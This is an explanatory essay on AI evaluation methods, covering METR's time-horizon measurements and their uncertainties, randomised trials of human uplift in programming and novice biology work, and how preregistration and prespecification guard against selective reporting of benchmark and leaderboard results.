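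These differences become large when people extrapolate. In version 1.1, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a time horizon of five hours and 20 minutes. After another year of growth, the horizon would be about 19 hours at the rate since 2019, 37 hours at the rate since 2023 and 92 hours at the rate since 2024. All three forecasts assume exponential growth and use METR's figures.

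### When the tasks run out

To find a 50 per cent horizon, evaluators need tasks that the model fails about half the time. As models improve, fewer of METR's tasks meet that condition. The suite is then close to saturation, and evaluators have to extend the curve beyond the data.

Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are 20 tasks of 16 hours each, and the slope of the curve, β, is 0.6. The model's estimated horizon is about 26 hours if it solves 12 of them, 43 hours if it solves 14, and 79 hours if it solves 16. Solving four more tasks triples the estimate, even if the evaluators know the slope exactly.

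*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the rate of growth since 2023, time horizons would take about 16 months to rise from the bottom of that interval to the top. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the test suite has few very long tasks and the human times for those tasks are more often guesses. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and solved four reliably.

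Adding long tasks helps reduce the uncertainty. Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from about 21 hours to 12. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks. If four people attempt a 40-hour task, METR has to pay for up to 160 hours of expert work to time it, and some of the four may fail. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

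### The November 2026 update

METR then moved to a harder suite, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper's full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The suite has much longer tasks than before, as well as open-ended tasks that require judgement.

Growth continued on the longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the two recent rates in version 1.1, so it isn't evidence that progress has sped up since January. METR's original figure was seven months, not the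 four that some press reports used for comparison.

The working-week figure is also less reliable than the five hours that METR reported for Opus 4.5, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If the estimators tend to think that week-long tasks would take two weeks, the best models' horizons will be too long by a similar factor.

Two of the new tasks tested judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own use and METR staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, states that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 received the grade "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". In the other, models scored philosophical arguments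 and did worse than people.

There are too few such tasks to fit a trend, and even with more of them, the time horizon might not suit them. The formula requires each run to be scored as a success or a failure. That is simple for a program that either works or doesn't, but for the design of an evaluation, the success rate depends on how demanding the judges are, so a stricter panel would give the same model a shorter horizon. Matt Putz of METR told *MIT Technology Review* that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

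### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. They also used item response theory to estimate how hard each task was for the models, independently of its exact length.

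The curve is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people 20 minutes is barely more difficult for models than one that takes people three. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. A rise in a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller gain than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and cover the same distance on METR's chart. This is an example of Lewis's complaint that capability measures lack equal units.

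Nguyen and Fithian's new curves also predicted success better on tasks left out of the fitting. They did better than a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period. The new estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's 95 per cent intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the re-analysis changes the earlier part of the trend more than the latest estimates.

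Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They found that METR's published horizons match their estimates of each model's general ability almost perfectly, and more closely than they match the corrected horizons. The chart seems to be a good measure of skill at METR's tasks, and a less accurate measure of the human time on its axis. They warn that the relation may bend again for tasks longer than those in the suite, and that a straight-line model would not reveal the bend.

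The human times are uncertain too, but METR's method treats them as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty makes the confidence intervals for horizons 14 per cent wider. Taking account of people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, since the successful times come from those who found the task manageable. METR notes a bias in the other direction, because its contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who works on a project every day and so probably take longer.

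If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, an error as large as the typical spread between people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. An error that grows with task length would be worse because it would also distort the doubling time. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

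### Tidy tasks and untidy work

Critics of the time horizon mostly object to the tasks used to measure it. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score them. Most professional work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project, and often other people. It also rarely comes with an automatic test of success.

In November 2026, AI companies published figures that allow a rough comparison between METR's suite and everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how coding agents, models that write and run software, perform inside the company. They completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If a typical task takes three hours and β is again 0.6, the 50 per cent horizon is about two and a half hours, compared with a working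 week on METR's suite. Results also varied widely by kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failing at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons on real work with those extrapolated from METR's chart, using a success rate of 80 per cent. He calculated that the horizon on real work was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated horizons were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

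Part of this gap arises because Naam extrapolated the models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using horizons measured by METR. His method assumes that the relationship between the index and the time horizon stays the same. Some of the tasks employees give models may also be impossible, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. Impossible tasks have a large effect on horizons at high success rates. If no one can do 15 per cent of the tasks, a model has to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall, which at β = 0.6 makes its 80 per cent horizon five times shorter. That is a large effect, but far less than a factor of 33. Growth may also look slow because employees give models harder work as the models improve.

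METR can fairly reply that it never made the claim Naam refutes. It states on its page that a horizon of eight hours does not mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. It also reports that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Naam's argument is much stronger against forecasters who read the chart as a timetable for automating research than against METR's measurements.

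A second complaint is that the tasks come from a few technical fields. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The time a task takes humans also does not always predict whether a model will succeed at it. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR's own researchers found little relation between the two on video-understanding tasks. Mertens and colleagues reported in April 2026 that human time was also a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. One can still calculate a horizon when human time predicts success poorly, but it describes very little.

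Developers also concentrate on fields where success is easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct answers. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in other kinds of work. METR's software tasks can also be checked automatically, so their trend probably outpaces progress on work that is harder to check.

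The time horizon can also understate what models can do. Cotra's post mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, much longer than the agents' measured horizons. However, the results were not perfect, and the projects were exceptionally well specified, even compared with METR's tasks.

### What a decision can rest on

The time horizon is strong evidence of rapid progress on self-contained software tasks. In version 1.1, it rose from about three and a half minutes for the first GPT-4 to more than five hours for Opus 4.5, a roughly ninetyfold increase in less than three years. No plausible error in the human times is nearly that large. Even without the growth below 30 minutes, where human time is a poor guide to difficulty, the increase is tenfold. The time horizon is much weaker evidence of the length of task a particular model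 can handle at work, and it can't by itself show when models will be able to run a research project.

If a company ties safeguards to a time horizon, the way the horizon is measured could decide whether the safeguards apply. Suppose the company promises stronger safeguards for any model with a 50 per cent horizon above three hours. GPT-5's horizon is 138 minutes on METR's original suite, which is below the threshold, and 214 minutes on version 1.1, which is above it. The company would have to name the version of the suite in its promise and say what happens when METR replaces it.

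A cautious company might instead act on the upper end of the confidence interval, because the danger is underestimating a model. With a limit of 16 hours, that rule would have required stronger safeguards for Opus 4.5 on the original suite, where the interval reached 21 hours. It would not have required them on version 1.1, where the interval reached only 12 hours, even though the central estimate was higher. Under this rule, a company that wanted to avoid the safeguards would have a good reason to pay for more long tasks.

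## Do test scores predict what people can do with a model?

The time horizon, like most benchmark scores, describes what a model can do on its own. Many decisions depend instead on uplift, which is how much the model improves what people can do. A safety team considering restrictions on biology answers wants to know how many more novices would succeed at dangerous work with the model's help. Someone forecasting the pace of AI research wants to know how much faster researchers would work with it. Benchmarks are much easier to repeat than experiments on people, so evaluators would save a lot of effort if scores predicted uplift. The experiments so far suggest that scores predict it only loosely.

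### How a trial measures uplift

To measure uplift, researchers run a randomised trial, deciding by lot who gets the model so that the groups differ only by chance in everything else. A company can't measure uplift by comparing people who already use its model with people who don't, because the users may also be more skilled or more motivated. In the trial, the comparison group keeps its ordinary tools, such as internet search, so that researchers can measure what the model adds to them. Researchers also choose one primary outcome in advance, because if they tested twenty unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent level, they could expect one to look significant by luck.

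The result is an estimate with an interval. In the earlier example, 12 of 40 people succeeded with a model and 8 of 40 without it, an uplift of 10 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval is roughly

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 40)

which runs from −9 to +29 points. The model may have made people slightly worse, or it may have more than doubled their success rate. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from 4 to 16 points.

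Most trials are closer to the smaller size. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 110 participants per study in interviews with 16 researchers who run these trials.

### Experienced programmers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports one of the best-known trials, which METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on mature open-source projects they already knew well. They listed real tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. Randomising tasks instead of people let METR compare each developer's work under both conditions, which helps with so few participants.

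The primary outcome was task completion time. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 per cent. This is good evidence against a large speedup for these developers at that time, but weak evidence about the size of the slowdown, since the interval almost reaches zero.

Benchmark scores had suggested the opposite. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, the best models of the time solved 40 to 52 per cent without human help. Earlier experiments on artificial programming tasks had also generally found that AI made people faster. The developers' expertise may explain part of the difference, because a model helps less when someone already knows the code well. The benchmark may also have credited models with work that the developers would have had to redo.

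### Code that passes the tests and fails the review

SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check whether a model's proposed code change, or patch, fixes the problem. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the patch and decides whether to accept it. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier, without telling them which patches came from models.

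The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of the human patches, although all of them had previously been accepted. METR therefore scaled the scores so that 68 per cent acceptance counted as 100, and a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50. On this scale, scores from the automated tests averaged 24 points higher than scores from the maintainers' decisions, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, for reasons that included bad writing, ignoring the project's conventions, breaking code elsewhere and failing to solve the original problem.

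This supports the idea that the benchmark overstated how useful the models were, and METR says it makes the 2025 slowdown slightly less surprising. But the models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after review. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers may have recognised some human patches as ones their projects had already accepted, which would raise the ceiling and exaggerate the gap. METR also found signs that maintainers' acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores. But when it looked only at models that were the best available at their release, the difference was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

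Automated tests can also reject valid solutions if they were written for one particular fix, as OpenAI has pointed out. METR looked for such cases and found one among 27 problems, too few to change its result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended a different benchmark because SWE-bench Verified had become increasingly contaminated. Contamination probably doesn't explain METR's gap, however, since a model that had memorised the accepted fix should have satisfied the maintainers as well as the tests.

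### When people won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, submitted more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

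METR considers both estimates unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

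Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI. AI cuts the time by 10 per cent on six of them and by 60 per cent on the other four, for an average saving of 30 per cent. If the developer withholds the four tasks on which AI helps most, METR will measure a saving of only 10 per cent, however carefully it randomises the rest.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, so they couldn't say how long either had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable" and concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggest. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, found speedups from 5 to 25 per cent depending on the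 tasks and developers. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour high speedups, to see how much selection might be hiding, so 25 per cent isn't a best guess.

Records of ordinary work avoid these refusals, but they have no randomly assigned comparison group. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. If AI caused these increases, a trial that measures only how long it takes to write code will overstate the benefit to a company.

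### Novices in a biology laboratory

Results on biology benchmarks were more alarming than those on programming ones. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates the effects of AI on biology, tested whether this knowledge would help beginners do hands-on biology work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

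The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them tasks that together represent part of the work of producing a virus. It randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

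The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes in total, the trial could not rule out that AI access cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had chosen the sample size assuming that 18.8 per cent would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the success rate they saw in the group without AI, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

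The other results favour AI slightly. The group with AI did better at four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. That group also had a higher pass rate at 21 of the 22 steps that staff monitored, but these results aren't independent, because only people who passed an early step could reach a later one. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models from mid-2025 therefore probably gave novices modest help, and a very large effect is unlikely.

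Most experts had expected AI to help more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 27 per cent with AI. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 per cent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8 and 16 per cent, but they also overestimated the help from AI.

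### Why the laboratory result was so different

One explanation is that novices can't get at the information in the models, because they ask less precise questions than the experts who write benchmarks. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at the one task for which the researchers could test this.

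Novices can also do much better with AI when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on biology benchmarks and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. So inexperience with AI can't fully explain the laboratory result.

Perhaps physical work requires skills that text conveys poorly. Consistent with this explanation, both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

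In November 2026, researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND offered a third explanation, that some of the participants' apparent lack of practical skill was due to bad advice from the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, draws on the participants' conversations with the models and examines a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group passed this step, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) went on to complete the practical work. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, and the success rate among those 29 could have been as high as 41 per cent.

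This affects how long the result stays valid. Better models won't necessarily improve people's manual skill, but they can stop giving bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with poor prompts than the 2025 models did. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. That is plausible, but improvement at one planning step doesn't show how many more people would finish the whole sequence.

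Other trials have found anything from no effect to a large one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work. OpenAI's 2024 study of 100 people found at most mild uplift, and an Anthropic laboratory study of eight people found no evidence of any. A later controlled trial found an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. These studies used different tasks, participants and models, so their results do not form a trend.

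### What a good trial looks like

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) adapts standards from medicine, psychology and economics. Its 33 guidelines follow from five principles. The outcome should capture the ability being studied, any difference in outcomes should be due to AI access, and researchers should say which people and settings the result applies to. The statistics should also support the conclusion, and outsiders should be able to check the work.

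Researchers should define the population, including its experience with AI, and fix the model version. They should register the plan in advance and record how much AI each person actually uses. Graders shouldn't know who had AI. Active Site did most of this. It blocked AI tools on the comparison group's computers, and only four of the 76 people in that group reported using AI occasionally to help with the study. But it gave participants new models as companies released them, so the trial measured access to a changing set of models.

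The guidelines make "intention to treat" the main analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, even if they drop out. In this analysis of one core task in Active Site's trial, 68.8 per cent of the AI group and 55.3 per cent of the internet group succeeded, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference. The second comparison is less trustworthy because access to AI may have affected who kept attending.

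Participants inevitably know whether they are using AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. This was a particular problem in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which tested whether AI agents help people reproduce the results of scientific papers. AI reduced the time they needed, but there were only five participants, all co-authors of the study. They published detailed session logs so that others could look for bias.

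*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, instead of the usual 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI had no effect. The confidence interval from METR's 2025 trial implies a p-value of about 0.03, so the slowdown it found would count only as suggestive under this rule. A trial needs about 70 per cent more participants to have the same 80 per cent chance of detecting a given effect at the stricter threshold.

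That standard protects against false alarms, which is sensible for claims about productivity. For dangerous abilities, missing a real effect may be worse than a false alarm, so a safety team should look closely at the upper end of the interval and not take a statistically insignificant result to mean that there is no uplift.

The guidelines also give researchers a sentence to fill in with the population, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect, the comparison and the period. In this form, Active Site's main result would be that, among novices in one Massachusetts laboratory, access to mid-2025 models lowered the share completing the core tasks by an estimated 1.4 percentage points over eight weeks, compared with the internet alone. The claim that AI can't help people make biological weapons doesn't fit this form, because no trial has tested it. The paper acknowledges that no one has yet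 tested whether following all 33 guidelines makes trials better.

### Slow, expensive and soon out of date

Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. A team of four worked on the biology trial for more than a year, according to a team member's post on the trial's lessons, published by METR (2026). Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another.

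The post argues that cost is therefore less of an obstacle than people assume, especially as models now beat most benchmarks within months. Adding another model to a trial also costs little once researchers have recruited the participants. But testing a model released after the trial ends requires new participants, as one of the researchers told Paskov and colleagues, whereas anyone can rerun a benchmark.

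The post proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to calibrate the benchmarks that companies run on every model. Suppose that in three trials, models scoring 40, 55 and 70 on a benchmark raised novices' success by 0, 2 and 5 percentage points. A company could then estimate that a new model scoring 65 would raise success by about 4 points. But Active Site's trial had a margin of error of seven or eight points, and with margins that large the pattern could easily be chance. The estimate would be even less reliable for a model scoring 95, far above any the trials covered. The relationship between benchmark scores and novices' success may also change as people get better at using AI, and surrogate endpoints in medicine have a similar problem.

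The proposal also assumes that a company can correct a mistake after release. If a trial finds large uplift a few months later, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Cheaper designs can answer some questions. Companies often give a new product to some users before others, and if the order doesn't depend on the users' skill or motivation, researchers can compare the two groups. This comparison suits questions about productivity better than questions about rare misuse. Researchers can also pilot a trial with AI agents in place of people, though Paskov and colleagues warn that agents may not behave as people do. For programming, METR is considering shorter experiments that pay developers more, as well as fixed tasks that developers can't choose.

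*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes a more basic objection, arguing after a small pilot that researchers should give up formal significance tests and describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Such detail can be useful, as the reanalysis of Active Site's conversations shows, because it revealed bad advice that the success rates alone did not. But a company deciding whether to add safeguards needs some estimate of how large the uplift is, and a description of a few people can't provide one. Researchers can collect both detailed descriptions and success rates, as Active Site did.

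For the worst harms, no ethical trial can measure the harm itself. Researchers can't recruit terrorists or ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they give ordinary people safer tasks and must judge how far the results apply to real attacks. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to make this judgement. The median forecaster put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 per cent. That estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it. The forecasters thus expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to roughly double the risk, since an outbreak depends on much more than laboratory skill.

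A trial might not find such an uplift until months after the model's release, and safeguards also take months to develop. The METR post therefore advises companies to build and test safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

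## What is gained by fixing a test before it is run?

Repeating an automated test of a model until the result looks right can take an afternoon, while doing the same with a laboratory trial on human volunteers would take years. In the hacking example, the company's staff tried four scaffolds, got scores from 38 to 57 per cent and chose the official one with the launch date in mind. Prespecification removes that choice, and preregistration lets other people check that the plan was made before the test was run.

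Undisclosed choices can distort a result even when everyone is honest. A team that gets a disappointing score looks for a bug, fixes it and runs the test again, but it has little reason to look when the score is pleasing. Each decision is sensible, but the team ends up correcting errors that lower its score and missing those that raise it.

### How choices inflate a result

Suppose a new training method has no effect on a model's behaviour. Researchers compare the old and new versions on twenty independent measures, such as flattery, refusals and factual errors, and test each at the 5 per cent level. The chance that none of the twenty comparisons is significant is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent. If the researchers publish only one false positive, readers see a p-value below 0.05 and have no way of knowing about the other nineteen comparisons.

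Measures taken from the same outputs usually overlap, so the chance of at least one false positive is below 64 per cent but still well above 5. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. Requiring p < 0.0025 in each of the twenty brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5 per cent. But readers can only apply the correction if they know the number of comparisons, which a registered plan lists.

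Choosing the best of several scores has a similar effect. Suppose ten set-ups, each a combination of prompt and scaffold, would each succeed at half of all possible tasks. On a test of 240 tasks with one attempt at each, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 240), or 3.2 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the set-up with the highest score looks about 5 points better than it is.

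The lowest-scoring of the ten set-ups looks about 5 points worse than it is. This matters more in tests of dangerous abilities, where a company may prefer a low score. If all ten set-ups face the same tasks, their errors are partly correlated and the bias is smaller, about 3.5 points if the correlation between scores is 0.5. Running the chosen set-up again on fresh tasks removes the bias, because the new score played no part in the choice.

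### Keeping the best of 27

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on two million of these contests and found that some companies were testing many unreleased variants of a model at once. The companies could then release the variant that scored best, while the other scores stayed private. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4.

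To see how much luck was involved, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that the difference was noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but a company that keeps the best of many scores benefits from this noise. If those margins are the usual 95 per cent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high.

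The two sides also disagree about how much companies gained in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on how widely the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simulated figures deserve little weight, especially because some of the simulated gain comes from picking variants that really are better.

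Arena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive after a model's release. Like rerunning the chosen set-up on fresh tasks, collecting new votes removes the part of the gain due to luck. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the leaderboard was marking the scores of models tested before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrived. Once the test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it or withhold the score. But companies may still test several unreleased variants privately, and the public doesn't learn how many did worse. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, had asked Arena to publish every score.

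### One experiment in 2,430 versions

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) explains that experiments on the behaviour of AI agents are so exposed to this problem because they are both cheap and flexible. A new version takes seconds and costs pennies. Researchers choose the model version, the wording of the prompt, the output length limit, how to treat refusals and how to turn answers into numbers, and the published paper need not mention the versions they abandoned. Psychologists also have many choices in designing an experiment, but every new version means recruiting and paying more people. Conventional benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring rules leave researchers fewer choices.

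The high cost of psychology studies did not make their published results reliable. When a large group of researchers repeated published psychology studies in 2015, only 36 per cent of the repeats gave statistically significant results, compared with 97 per cent of the originals. The effects in the repeats were about half as large as in the originals.

Vaccaro's demonstration tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. It combined nine models, three background instructions, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for extreme answers, which made 2,430 versions of one experiment. On the index that Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Scores across the versions ranged from below zero, where the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1.

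A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and present the result as robust. A reader who sees only those three can't tell whether the finding is general or the models were selected to show it. Some of the variation in results reflects real differences between models and between questions, and Vaccaro doesn't claim to have settled whether language models are prone to anchoring.

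Under Vaccaro's proposed template, researchers record the exact model version, the settings and the full text of every prompt before they collect data. If a language model grades the answers, they record its version and instructions too. They also state in advance how they will handle refused or garbled answers, and which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory. If they want to show that a result holds across prompts or models, they list every prompt or model beforehand and report the results for all of them. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the study. They may depart from the plan if they say so and explain why.

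Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration makes little sense for experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages people from searching for a version that works. That seems right. Sharing the code, another common suggestion, lets outsiders rerun the final version but doesn't reveal the earlier ones.

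A researcher can also run the whole experiment first and register it afterwards, which is a harder problem to solve. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to state that data collection has not begun and to give a history of pilot tests, but they can lie about both.

### Registering a study for the next model

When researchers register their plan for a medical trial, the patients' outcomes don't exist yet. But when they register a study of a language model that anyone can use, they may already have seen its answers. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, avoid this problem by using a model that does not exist yet. The researcher develops the study on current models, then registers the full procedure and the rules for which future models are eligible. Only the result from the first eligible model released after registration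 counts.

Thomas and colleagues meant this to counter p-hacking, the practice of trying one analysis after another until a result looks significant. They tested it on two tasks in which any positive finding had to be false. In one, models judged whether 100 scientific peer reviews were written by AI. The reviews date from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the researchers took the true share of AI-written reviews to be zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had no real tendency to be lower, so it was the correct answer for about 50 per cent of pairs.

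Thomas and colleagues ran 11 set-ups on 20 models from four companies. Some set-ups nudged the model towards the desired answer, for instance by suggesting that polished wording might be a sign of AI. Others changed the randomness of the output or presented ten items at once. A set-up counted as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the second day lower in at least 53 per cent of the diary pairs. They then checked whether the same set-up also succeeded on the next model released.

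Most successful manipulations failed on the next model: 17 of 23 in the review task (73.9 per cent, interval 53.5 to 87.5) and 32 of 44 in the diary task (72.7 per cent, interval 58.2 to 83.7). Even assuming that the researcher deliberately registered the most promising set-up, the protocol blocked at least 60 per cent of them.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice by registering their procedure on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven set-ups that had succeeded on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. This agrees with the earlier results but adds little to them, because all seven cases compare the same two models.

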